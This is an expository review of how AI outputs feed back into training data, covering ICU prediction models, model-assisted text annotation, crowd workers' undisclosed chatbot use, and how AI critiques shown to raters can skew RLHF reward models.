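Suppose the prediction is wrong, and she would recover with ordinary treatment. Her doctors believe the model and switch from trying to cure her to keeping her comfortable, and she dies. The records now show an alert followed by a death, so this mistake, called an adopted error, looks like a correct prediction.

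Now suppose the prediction is right, and her doctors respond by moving her to intensive care, and she survives. The records show an alert followed by a recovery, so the prevented event looks like a false alarm.

Either way, the record is accurate about what happened to her but misleading about what would have happened without the alert, which is what the next model needs to learn. Adopted errors and prevented events both contaminate the data, but adopted errors raise the predicted risk for patients like her, while prevented events lower it.

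Only adopted errors involve worse human judgement. Prevented events become more common as the model gets more accurate and staff respond better to its warnings, so good performance by both can contaminate the hospital's data.

Doctors can also adopt an error without changing the patient's fate, for example by entering the model's wrong diagnosis in the records.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of how adopted errors could build up. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the hospital doesn't offer them ECMO, and they die. After retraining, the model puts the chance for such patients at 0%. ECMO may have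 improved enough by then to save some of them, but the hospital has no data that would show it.

Hospital staff already respond to warning signs, so the events they prevent can distort the records even before the hospital installs a machine-learning model. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) compared how well haemoglobin and age predicted death within 24 hours at King's College Hospital in London. Low haemoglobin, which can be a sign of treatable bleeding, predicted death no better than chance, while age, which cannot be treated, was a far better predictor. The researchers ask whether a doctor called to an anaemic patient should see the oldest patient on the ward instead.

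A model trained on such records may learn to identify patients who will die even with treatment and miss those whom prompt treatment could save. The haemoglobin comparison illustrates this problem but doesn't measure it, since many anaemic patients were probably never in immediate danger.

### What happens when doctors trust a wrong prediction

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated doctors adopting a model's errors, using the records of about 31,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, roughly 10% of whom died. They trained a model to predict death and repeatedly updated it on later patients. When the model wrongly predicted a death, the simulation changed the patient's record to a death with a probability that represented the doctors' trust in the model. They left the records of missed deaths unchanged because they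 assumed those patients would have died even with treatment.

With full trust, the false positive rate (the share of survivors for whom the model predicts death) rose with each update. As a simplified example, suppose the developer sets the alarm threshold so that the model flags 20% of survivors. Out of 900 survivors, 180 get a false alarm, and with full trust they all enter the records as deaths, leaving 720 recorded survivors. When the developer resets the threshold to flag 20% of those, the model flags another 144. It now flags 324 of the 900 patients who would have survived without it, or 36%, although the rate calculated from the records is still 20%.

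If trust is γ and the actual false positive rate is currently *f*, the same reasoning gives a rate of 0.2 + 0.8γ*f* after the next update. This assumes that the model keeps ranking patients in the same order and that the developer sets each threshold on new data only.

| Trust | After one update | After five updates | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 52% | 56% |
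| 0.9 | 34% | 61% | 71% |
| 1 | 36% | 74% | 100% |

When doctors' trust in the model is at any level below 1, the rate settles, much as retraining does in the convergence theorem. Sceptical doctors also slowed the growth considerably in the full simulations. Adam and colleagues varied how often these doctors were wrong when they used their own judgement instead of following the model. Their error rate mattered much less than the model's false positive rate.

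A developer who tracks only the AUC, a common measure of accuracy, could easily miss the growth in false alarms. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. It depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it doesn't change when the threshold moves. In one simulation, the AUC stayed about the same over 50 updates while the false positive rate rose.

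Contamination also lowered the AUC of another type of model. A version not updated since 1997 did better than one updated every year on contaminated records, but worse than one updated on clean records. So a hospital that doesn't know how contaminated its records are can't tell whether updating its model would make it better or worse.

Adam and colleagues also simulated doctors who became more sceptical as the model got worse, by setting their trust to 1 minus its false positive rate. This slowed the growth for one type of model but not for another. The simulated doctors knew the model's false positive rate on uncontaminated records, which real doctors don't know.

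### Remedies for adopted errors

In the 2020 simulations, the best remedy was to leave every flagged patient out of the retraining data. This worked almost as well as an ideal filter that removed all the incorrect records and no others. Removing a random selection of recorded deaths worked nearly as well, but removing the flagged patients about whom the model was least confident did worse.

Retraining on all the data, including records from before deployment, also helped. Earlier researchers had recommended using only the latest year, because the model then adapts quickly when a hospital changes its record system. When the data contained adopted errors, using only the latest year was one of the worst options.

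Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, looked at what engineers can control. They simulated the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a recorded death, and found several choices that mattered:

- **The threshold.** The threshold with the best initial score (F1, which balances missed deaths against false alarms) flagged 19% of survivors. One that flagged 9% gave better performance in the long run.
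- **The size of the model.** With many false alarms, large neural networks deteriorated faster than simple models because they could fit the wrong records more closely. Standard techniques against overfitting reduced the damage substantially.
- **Old data.** Frequent retraining did no measurable extra harm as long as the developer kept the old records. When the developer discarded them, frequent retraining made things worse.

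Methods for finding wrong labels are much better at catching random mistakes than at catching adopted errors, which follow a pattern the model has already learned. On a set of credit records, none of the three methods tested found adopted errors more reliably than chance.

Adam and colleagues suggest asking doctors for their opinion just before and just after they see the model's prediction. They suggest doing this for a random sample of patients, because asking about every patient would disrupt the doctors' work too much. The difference between the two opinions shows how much the model sways the doctors, and the developer can leave out the kinds of cases where the model's predictions are unreliable.

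### What happens when treatment works

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) objected in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* that the 2020 simulations assumed unrealistic neglect and rigid obedience to wrong predictions. Their own simulations focus on prevented events and use 130,000 intensive-care admissions from Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and the same Boston hospital.

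Their main variable is the effective intervention rate, the share of the model's correct alerts that lead staff to act and prevent the event. They also included a small amount of neglect, in which staff reliance on the model's reassurance causes a bad outcome for 1% of the relevant patients.

The study appeared in a medical journal in October 2023. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* gives the published losses for three scenarios:

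| Scenario | How the model interferes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital retrains a model that predicts death | Prevented deaths look like false alarms | 9–39% of specificity after one retraining |
| A developer builds a new model to predict death after the hospital has used one for kidney injury | Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths | 8–15% of specificity |
| Both models run at once | Acting on one prediction makes the other out of date | 1–28% of effective accuracy |

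Specificity is the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. The percentages are relative, so the 39% loss means that specificity falls from 0.44 to 0.27. Out of 1,000 survivors, the model then wrongly flags 730 instead of 560.

The kidney example shows that one model can contaminate another model's training data. In the records used to build the new model, 404 of 1,074 deaths followed a kidney injury. The kidney model prevented 18 of those deaths at an effective intervention rate of 5% and 185 at a rate of 50%.

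In the retraining scenario, an intervention rate of only 5% caused most of the drop in average specificity seen at 50%. Specificity averaged 0.60 with no intervention, 0.48 at 5% and 0.41 at 50%.

Neglect of patients the model called safe may be part of the reason. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and that the model flags 90 of them and correctly leaves 396 survivors unflagged. If staff save 5% of the 90, they prevent four or five deaths, but if 1% of the 396 die from neglect, that adds about four. After each retraining, Vaid and colleagues reset the threshold to catch 90% of recorded deaths, and a few deaths among patients with very low scores can lower it a lot. If their comparison without intervention also had no neglect, as their description suggests, some of the loss came from complacent staff rather than successful treatment. But Vaid and colleagues say that retraining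 can impair a model even with little or no neglect.

The researchers' remedies worked only partly. When they told the model which patients had received care because of a prediction, it relied on that information too heavily and did worse on new patients. Leaving those patients out restored some performance measures but not specificity. Both methods require the hospital to record which predictions staff acted on. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start tracking this promptly.

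### A hundred alerts in Toronto

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used a warning system called CHARTwatch since October 2020. According to *From compute to care*, the system updates its predictions every hour and sends high-risk alerts to phones carried by doctors and charge nurses on the hospital's general medicine wards. To decide whether to retrain it, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts (*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*).

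Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Whether they agreed with an alert was associated with what they did next, such as examining the patient, ordering tests or starting treatment.

Colacci and colleagues then simulated retraining over a range of conditions. In the simulation closest to what they had observed, CHARTwatch flagged 70% of the patients who would deteriorate, and the effective intervention rate was 10%. They concluded that contamination lowers CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2% at any one retraining, but that the losses add up. If each retraining lowered the AUC by the full 2%, five would lower it by about 10%.

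This is the best available link between the simulations and a real ward, but it is an estimate, because the researchers did not retrain the live system and measure the result. The 10% is also uncertain, because someone had to judge whether each patient would have deteriorated without the alert, and the sample was small. Even if all 100 alerts were included in the calculation, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 18%.

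### Why the Toronto estimate is so much smaller

The main reason is that the Toronto estimate involves far fewer wrong records. Of 2,000 patients in the 2020 simulation, about 200 die and 1,800 survive. If clinicians trust the model fully and its false positive rate is 20%, 360 survivors are wrongly recorded as deaths, which is more than the number of real deaths. If 100 of 2,000 patients on a Toronto ward would otherwise deteriorate, CHARTwatch flags 70 of them and clinicians prevent the event in 7, so 7 records are wrong. The simulated hospital therefore has about 50 times as many wrong records.

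Acting on an alert doesn't always help, which limits how many events are prevented. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* separates how often an alert leads to an additional treatment from how often that treatment works. If clinicians treat half of the patients with correct alerts and the treatment works for a fifth of those, the effective intervention rate is 10%. Logan Ellis and colleagues cite two randomised trials in which alerts about kidney injury changed what doctors did without improving patients' outcomes. At the non-teaching hospitals in one trial, 15.6% of patients died with the alerts and 8.6% without them.

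The studies also use different measures, and a small change in AUC can accompany a large rise in false alarms, as the 2020 simulations showed. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the AUC in one of Vaid and colleagues' simulations fell from 0.82 to 0.74 after a single retraining, with an effective intervention rate of only 5%. Vaid and colleagues also assumed some neglect, which the Toronto estimate does not seem to include, and this may explain part of the difference.

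The Toronto estimate also leaves out adopted errors. A wrong alert on a general ward usually leads someone to check the patient, which is unlikely to cause deterioration, and clinicians disagreed with a third of the alerts. But one possible response to an alert was to review the patient's goals of care, which can lead to a decision to stop aggressive treatment. The small loss in AUC is therefore reassuring about prevented events, but it doesn't show that doctors' judgement stays independent of the model.

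### What discarding cases costs

Colacci and colleagues also tried removing every patient who had an alert but no recorded deterioration, because the alert might have prevented it. They conclude that this may reduce contamination.

But most of the patients removed this way could be genuine false alarms. In the Toronto example, suppose one alert in three is correct, so CHARTwatch flags 210 patients and 70 of them would deteriorate without the alert. Clinicians prevent 7 of those events, leaving 63 in the records.

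| Retraining data | Flagged patients | Share who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| What would have happened without alerts | 210 | 33% |
| Everyone | 210 | 30% |
| Without flagged patients who had no event | 63 | 100% |
| Without any flagged patients | 0 | – |

The developer discards 147 patients to remove 7 misleading records. In the remaining data, everyone who looked high-risk deteriorated, so the next model cannot learn from the last one's false alarms. In this example, discarding the patients distorts apparent risk far more than the misleading records did. The next model could still rank patients well and have a good AUC, and including records from before deployment would reduce the distortion.

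Removing every flagged patient, as Adam and colleagues did, avoids that distortion but discards 63 of the 93 recorded events. The new data then contain only the cases the old model missed.

Which records to remove also depends on the kind of contamination. Adopted errors appear in the records as alerts followed by an event, so removing alerts that had no event leaves all of these errors in place. A developer who misjudges which kind of contamination is more common could discard good records and keep bad ones.

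Hospitals could instead collect some records that the model has not influenced. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest trials that randomly assign whole units or hospitals to work with or without a model. These trials would mainly test whether the model helps patients, but the units without it would also supply clean data for retraining. Such trials are slow and expensive, and they are hard to justify once a hospital knows that the alerts save lives.

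Another option they discuss is to predict what would happen to a patient under a specific treatment. Ideally, developers would use data from randomised trials. If they use ordinary records, they have to assume they know all the important reasons why doctors treated some patients and not others.

### European and American rules on updates

Article 14(4)(b) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not achieve much, since a specific warning only partly protected Skitka's participants. Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after they reach the market to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The term "biased outputs" fits adopted errors better than prevented events, in which the output was correct.

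It is unclear whether Article 15(4) applies to offline retraining, where the system stays fixed until the developer replaces it with a new version. On a narrow reading, it covers only systems that keep learning while in use. Article 10(2)(f) is a firmer basis because it applies regardless of when the training takes place. It requires providers to examine their training data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. A new version may also need a new assessment before it goes on the market, unless the provider planned for the change in the original assessment.

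None of these requirements applies yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law itself, European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) lists the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses named in Annex III of the Act
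- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under the EU product laws in Annex I

Medical devices are in Annex I, so a ward warning system would normally have until August 2028.

Even that date may not apply to hospitals. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would reform the medical device rules and change the list in Annex I. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that this would take medical devices out of the AI Act. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has largely kept the proposal.

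In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles planned updates through predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. A manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates without a new application each time. Offline retraining fits this process well.

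A plan's protection against contamination depends on the test data. If the manufacturer tests a new version on recent outcomes from hospitals that use the device, errors that clinicians adopted from the device could help a worse model pass, and events that they prevented after a warning could make a better one fail. Testing on records from hospitals that don't use the device would avoid both problems, if their patients are similar enough.

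## Text annotators who see or fetch a model's answer

The effects of AI assistance are easier to study in text annotation than in hospitals. Researchers can give the same sentence to several people and show a model's suggestion to only some of them, but nobody can observe how a hospital patient would have fared without an alert. The effect on training is also more direct in text annotation, because the annotators' answers are often the training data.

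### Correcting a parser's output

Linguists have been correcting programs' output for decades. They build treebanks, collections of sentences in which annotators mark each word's part of speech, the word it depends on and the grammatical relation between the two. In "the red ball", "red" depends on "ball". Developers use treebanks to train and test parsers, programs that analyse sentence structure. In the early 1990s, the team behind the Penn Treebank, a standard English collection, compared tagging words from scratch with correcting a program's tags. They concluded that correcting was faster, more consistent and more accurate. Later projects in German, French, Arabic and other languages also started from automatic output.

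Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested how seeing a model's answer affects the data annotators produce. Five trained students worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and a second reviewed it. A third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another, RBG. Reviewers didn't know whether an analysis came from a person or a program, and they had to explicitly approve or change each word's annotation on the form.

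This produced three answer keys for the same sentences. The table shows how often each parser got both the link and the relation right, according to each key:

| Answer key | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers' output is the same in every row, so the differences come from the keys. The parsers did equally well on the key written from scratch, but each led by about four points on the key that students made by correcting its output. The two corrected keys took the same amount of human work, so anchoring is the most likely explanation. Students who corrected Turbo's output changed its analysis of about 11% of words, while the key written from scratch disagreed with it on about 18%.

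The fifth student judged the disagreements between the keys without knowing which was which. These judges preferred the key written from scratch for 58% to 64% of the disputed links and relations. Extra effort may explain part of this, since two people worked on that key and only one on each of the others. The Penn Treebank team's comparison, which favoured correction, had no such extra review.

When a reviewer had approved an analysis that only one parser gave, the judges preferred the version written from scratch about 79% of the time. When both parsers gave it, the judges had little or no preference. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest, but did not test, having annotators review the parts where several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch. Each parser also scored higher on the key made by reviewing the other parser's output than on the key written from scratch, so reviewers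 probably let through some of the choices that parsers share.

### Labels with no single right answer

Treebank annotators have detailed rules to follow, but many labelling jobs depend more on interpretation. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators labelled each excerpt with whichever of 20 themes applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" or "Getting back to normal".

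For the full experiment, Schroeder and colleagues recruited 410 annotators (350 according to the conference abstract) through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and collected more than 7,000 annotations. Five people labelled each of the 200 New York excerpts under each condition, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without suggestions, another saw a list of "suggested tags" from GPT-4, a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth saw GPT-4's choices already highlighted in the form. The researchers also tested the plain list with suggestions from a second model, Llama 3.1, and with conversations from Boston.

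The suggestions did not save time. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per New York excerpt without help, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions and 91 seconds with Llama's. The assisted groups were also asked to rate the suggestions, which may explain part of the extra time. Assisted annotators felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that tested basic understanding.

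Annotators' labels moved much closer to GPT-4's when they saw its suggestions. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them, depending on the format. All five annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of its themes when they worked unaided and on 38% when its choices were already highlighted. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this shift.

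Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to grade the models by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the majority label from unassisted annotators, but 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The largest increase was for GPT-4 on "Health Education & Support", from 0.20 to 0.76. A developer who used the assisted labels as a test set would think that both models were nearly ready to use.

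The conclusions someone might draw from the conversations also changed. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination in the unassisted labels, with 4 excerpts. With GPT-4's text suggestions, it had 19 and tied for second most common.

None of this proves that the assisted labels were worse. Unaided annotators often disagreed with one another, and GPT-4 may have pointed out themes they had overlooked. It would be useful to compare the assisted and unaided labels with those of the community workers, who wrote the list of themes and labelled excerpts themselves.

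Assistance matters most for subjective tasks partly because it is hard to settle whether a suggestion is right. An annotator can look up a suggested date, but can check the suggestion that a remark shows "resilience" only against their own reading, so they have little reason to reject it if it is plausible. Disagreement between annotators can also be useful. A developer building a filter for hateful posts may want to know that a post offends some readers and not others, and suggestions can hide that split by making annotators appear to agree. Asking a second model wouldn't necessarily help, because GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the unassisted annotators.

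### Which errors people catch

When a task has correct answers, researchers can count the errors that annotators miss. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online participants each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether that value was correct. The researchers had prepared these values by hand to control the errors.

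The experiment randomly varied three things. Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggested one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. Only the last seven tables counted toward the results, and the suggested value was wrong in four of them.

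Having to enter a correction made people reject fewer values. They missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who didn't have to enter corrections, and this difference disappeared after adjustment for participants' characteristics and time on the task.

Equally accurate annotations can still be worse training data, because the required corrections shifted the mix of mistakes from the annotators' own toward the model's. But few developers would deploy a model that is wrong on four items out of seven. Most of a better model's suggestions would be correct, so avoiding needless corrections would matter more.

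Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions had a clear effect. These participants had suggestions to check, unlike the people offered bonuses in the knapsack study. Beck and colleagues note that the bonus may have been too small or too hard to win.

Attitudes to AI were a better predictor of performance. At least a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered survey questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate. This part of the study was not randomised, so something else about the sceptics may explain why they did better. Even so, a company may catch fewer of its model's labelling errors if it has its own AI enthusiasts check the labels.

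Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those where the value came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that took knowledge of the reporting rules to spot. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the missed errors people would have made on their own.

### What the model leaves out

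Annotators often also have to find things the model has not marked. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied this task with 18 clinicians, 14 of whom were still in medical school. The clinicians marked symptoms, drugs, procedures and other medical concepts in hospital notes and matched each to one of more than 400,000 standard terms.

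In the first stage, some clinicians highlighted a phrase and then saw ten suggested terms. When the list contained the right term, they searched for another only 17% of the time. When the system had no right term for a phrase, they searched more than 80% of the time, so they had learned where it was weak. The researchers also removed the right term from some lists that would normally have included it. Clinicians who saw these lists searched 73% of the time and on average labelled 53% of the phrases correctly, compared with 76% for clinicians in the other groups.

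In the second stage, the system had already marked and labelled about three quarters of the phrases. The typical clinician accepted 17% of its wrong labels, but one accepted 58%. Ten clinicians accepted "persistence", a term for mental perseverance, as the label for a patient's persistent cough. Some clinicians saw flags where the system was unsure, but the flags made no noticeable difference.

The larger problem was that clinicians with suggestions missed more of the phrases that the system had not marked. The median clinician with suggestions marked 58% of these phrases, compared with 74% for the median clinician without them. Only three people worked without suggestions, but each clinician's own first-stage results support the finding. Compared with the first stage, the share of these phrases that clinicians marked fell by an average of 12% among those who now had suggestions and rose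 by 4% among those who did not. The clinicians didn't notice this, and said in the exit survey that the suggestions had made the remaining phrases easier to find.

The clinicians still found slightly more of the concepts overall with suggestions, and that overall result is what matters if a hospital uses the labels directly. But if the labels are used for training, unmarked phrases do the same harm as unmarked polyps in colonoscopy videos, because the next system may learn to skip what the current one missed.

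### Chatbots that nobody authorised

Annotators can also get suggestions that the developer didn't supply. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The researchers trained a detector on summaries that people wrote before ChatGPT existed and on summaries that the researchers generated with ChatGPT. The detector classified 99% of test summaries correctly.

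The detector rated 21 of the 46 new summaries at least 50% likely to be machine-written, and 15 at least 98% likely. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore estimated that workers had used a chatbot for 33% to 46% of the summaries. They checked this estimate against keystroke records, which the detector did not use. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the detector classed all five as human. But the sample was tiny, and the researchers chose the job because it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

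In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task on Prolific in July 2023 and got similar estimates. They then ran a trial with 720 workers to try to stop them from using language models. Estimated use was 28% among workers without restrictions. It fell to 16% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use a chatbot and also either disabled copying and pasting or showed the text as an image.

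The request had a drawback, because workers who received it kept fewer of the abstract's essential terms in the summaries that the detector classed as human. The apparent chatbot summaries kept more of these terms than the human ones (40% compared with 31%) but were much more similar to one another. Asking workers afterwards was not a reliable check, since only 11 of the 31 with the clearest signs of chatbot use admitted it.

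More recent estimates vary widely. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin ran a survey about drones and privacy (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They mainly looked for people who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people in each group. Many of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few coordinated operators may account for part of the 84%.

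The best evidence so far comes from workers' ChatGPT histories rather than guesses based on text or keystrokes. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., 2026) matched the donated histories of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, to records of the studies they had completed. About 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at some point, but they had used it for only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and this share did not rise over more than three years.

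Whether such use harms a set of labels depends on how often it affects most of the answers to the same item. The last column of this table calculates how often three or more of five answers would involve a chatbot, if every answer were equally and independently likely to:

| Place and time | Task | Estimated chatbot use | Three or more of five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Summaries | 33–46% | 20–43% |
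| Prolific, July 2023 | Summaries | 33–35% | 21–24% |
| Mechanical Turk, mid-2025 | Privacy survey | 84% | 97% |
| Prolific, mid-2025 | Privacy survey | 8% | 0.5% |
| Prolific, December 2022 to February 2026 | More than 127,000 studies | 1% | 0.001% |

At 1%, majority voting would remove almost all of the chatbot's errors. But chatbot use was uneven in the donated records, where 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. A worker usually takes a research study once, whereas an annotator may label thousands of items for a developer. A project that hired two or three heavy users could therefore have a serious problem even if the average worker rarely used a chatbot.

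The 1% figure covers only ChatGPT, and most of the workers also used other AI services. But it may be too high for Prolific as a whole, because the workers studied were weekly ChatGPT users. The records come from research studies, and paid labelling for AI companies may differ.

Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the submissions that involved ChatGPT, including all 60 where the instructions had clearly prohibited AI and a payment decision was on record. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free text from online workers, 44 had noticed signs of chatbot use. Most of the 44 excluded the affected answers, but six kept them without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

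### How this differs from training on synthetic text

Velutharambath and colleagues list model collapse among the risks of undisclosed chatbot use. In model collapse, developers train successive models on text from earlier ones, and the output loses rare content and becomes more uniform. The similarity among the chatbot summaries suggests how this could begin.

Developers who train directly on synthetic text know where it came from and can filter it or mix in human text, but those who unknowingly buy chatbot answers from annotators treat them as human-written and may even use them to check a model. Annotators also influence the result, because they decide when to ask the chatbot and what to keep. In 40% of the affected Prolific submissions, the worker had consulted ChatGPT only once.

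Annotators working for one developer may also ask another developer's chatbot, whose errors then pass into the first developer's model. This becomes a feedback loop only if the chatbot's developer later trains on the results.

### Keeping some judgements independent

Blocking copy and paste to discourage chatbot use can backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use a chatbot, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. On Prolific, they simply asked people not to use AI and flagged nobody for using it, although the difference from the original 8% could be due to chance.

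Blocking also removes the evidence that would have shown who used a chatbot. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), an annotation study of posts about well-being, prohibited AI in its instructions and blocked known browser agents (programs that can fill in the task themselves). Its interface instead flagged people who selected and copied text, which could also catch some people who copy a question into a chatbot and then click the answer it gives. About half of the affected submissions in the donated records involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for free text does not cover. Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking workers across studies, since a few workers account for most of the use.

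A developer that supplies the suggestions can ask annotators to answer before seeing them. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, summarise an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on decisions with AI advice. The experiment tested remedies such as making people decide first or wait for the advice, and these reduced overreliance more than explanations from the AI did. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance the most.

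The results were more mixed when Ashktorab and colleagues adapted the idea to writing training data. In their study, 34 people worked with a language model to write answers for a customer-support chatbot, and some of the model's drafts contained invented information. Steps such as reading the source document first or formulating an answer improved the data overall, but did not significantly reduce the harm from the invented information. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the model's text to it, even when the two conflicted. A developer who asks for a first answer should store it separately, because the final version may be worse.

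The language-learning company Duolingo has used this order in a real project. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators looked for clues about a speaker's age, gender or diet in short sentences, and made their own judgements before anyone considered the model's output. The model still helped decide which sentences to relabel, because the team concentrated on those where it disagreed with the old labels. A senior expert then checked a random sample and selected cases where the model and the new annotator disagreed. The project had no comparison group, so it shows that the procedure is practical but not how much it improves the labels. Also, only the random checks could catch mistakes that the annotator and the model shared.

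Levy and colleagues suggest having one annotator mark a text without seeing the system's suggestions, and a second then add anything that only the system found. This would protect the first annotator's initiative, but it needs more labour, and they did not test it.

An annotator's first answers are not always independent of the model either, because people can pick up its bias from earlier items, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did. A developer could better measure the model's influence by giving a random sample of items to people who have not worked with it. This need not be expensive. In the New York experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts without suggestions, taking an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, or about 15 hours in total.

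## OpenAI's code critics and the preference data behind RLHF

RLHF raters sometimes read an AI's critique of the answers they are comparing. In 2024 OpenAI published a detailed test of models that write such critiques, using data from its own RLHF pipeline. The formula behind most reward models shows what can go wrong if raters follow these critiques too readily.

### What an endorsement does to the reward model

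The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which Lambert derives in full. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

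Now suppose that raters also see which answer an assistant favours. The simplest way to represent its influence is to add a constant k to the endorsed answer's lead. When the assistant endorses A,

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + k).

If the answers are equally good and k is 1, the endorsed one wins 73% of the time. If the endorsed answer is worse by 0.5, it still wins σ(0.5), or 62%, of the time, compared with 38% without the assistant. The reward model gets the text of the answers and the raters' choices, but not the endorsement. To fit a 62% win rate, it has to score the worse answer 0.5 higher, which reverses the true order.

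| True lead of the endorsed answer | Wins without the assistant | Wins with k = 1 | Lead in the fitted reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 1 |
| −0.5 | 38% | 62% | 0.5 |
| −1 | 27% | 50% | 0 |
| −3 | 5% | 12% | −2 |

An endorsement therefore does most damage on close pairs. When one answer is clearly worse, raters still mostly reject it.

Collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't help. In the second row, a single rater picks the worse answer 62% of the time, a majority of five picks it 72%, and a majority of 101 picks it about 99%. Extra ratings only make the developer more certain of the wrong win rate, much as extra raters in the opening example failed to correct the mistakes of their shared assistant.

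If the assistant endorsed answers at random, the harm would be small. The better answer in that pair would win about 60% of the time instead of 62%, so it would still rank higher. The danger is greater when the endorsement depends on a feature of the text, such as a confident tone. The reward model can then learn to give an extra point for a confident tone, even in answers that no rater has seen.

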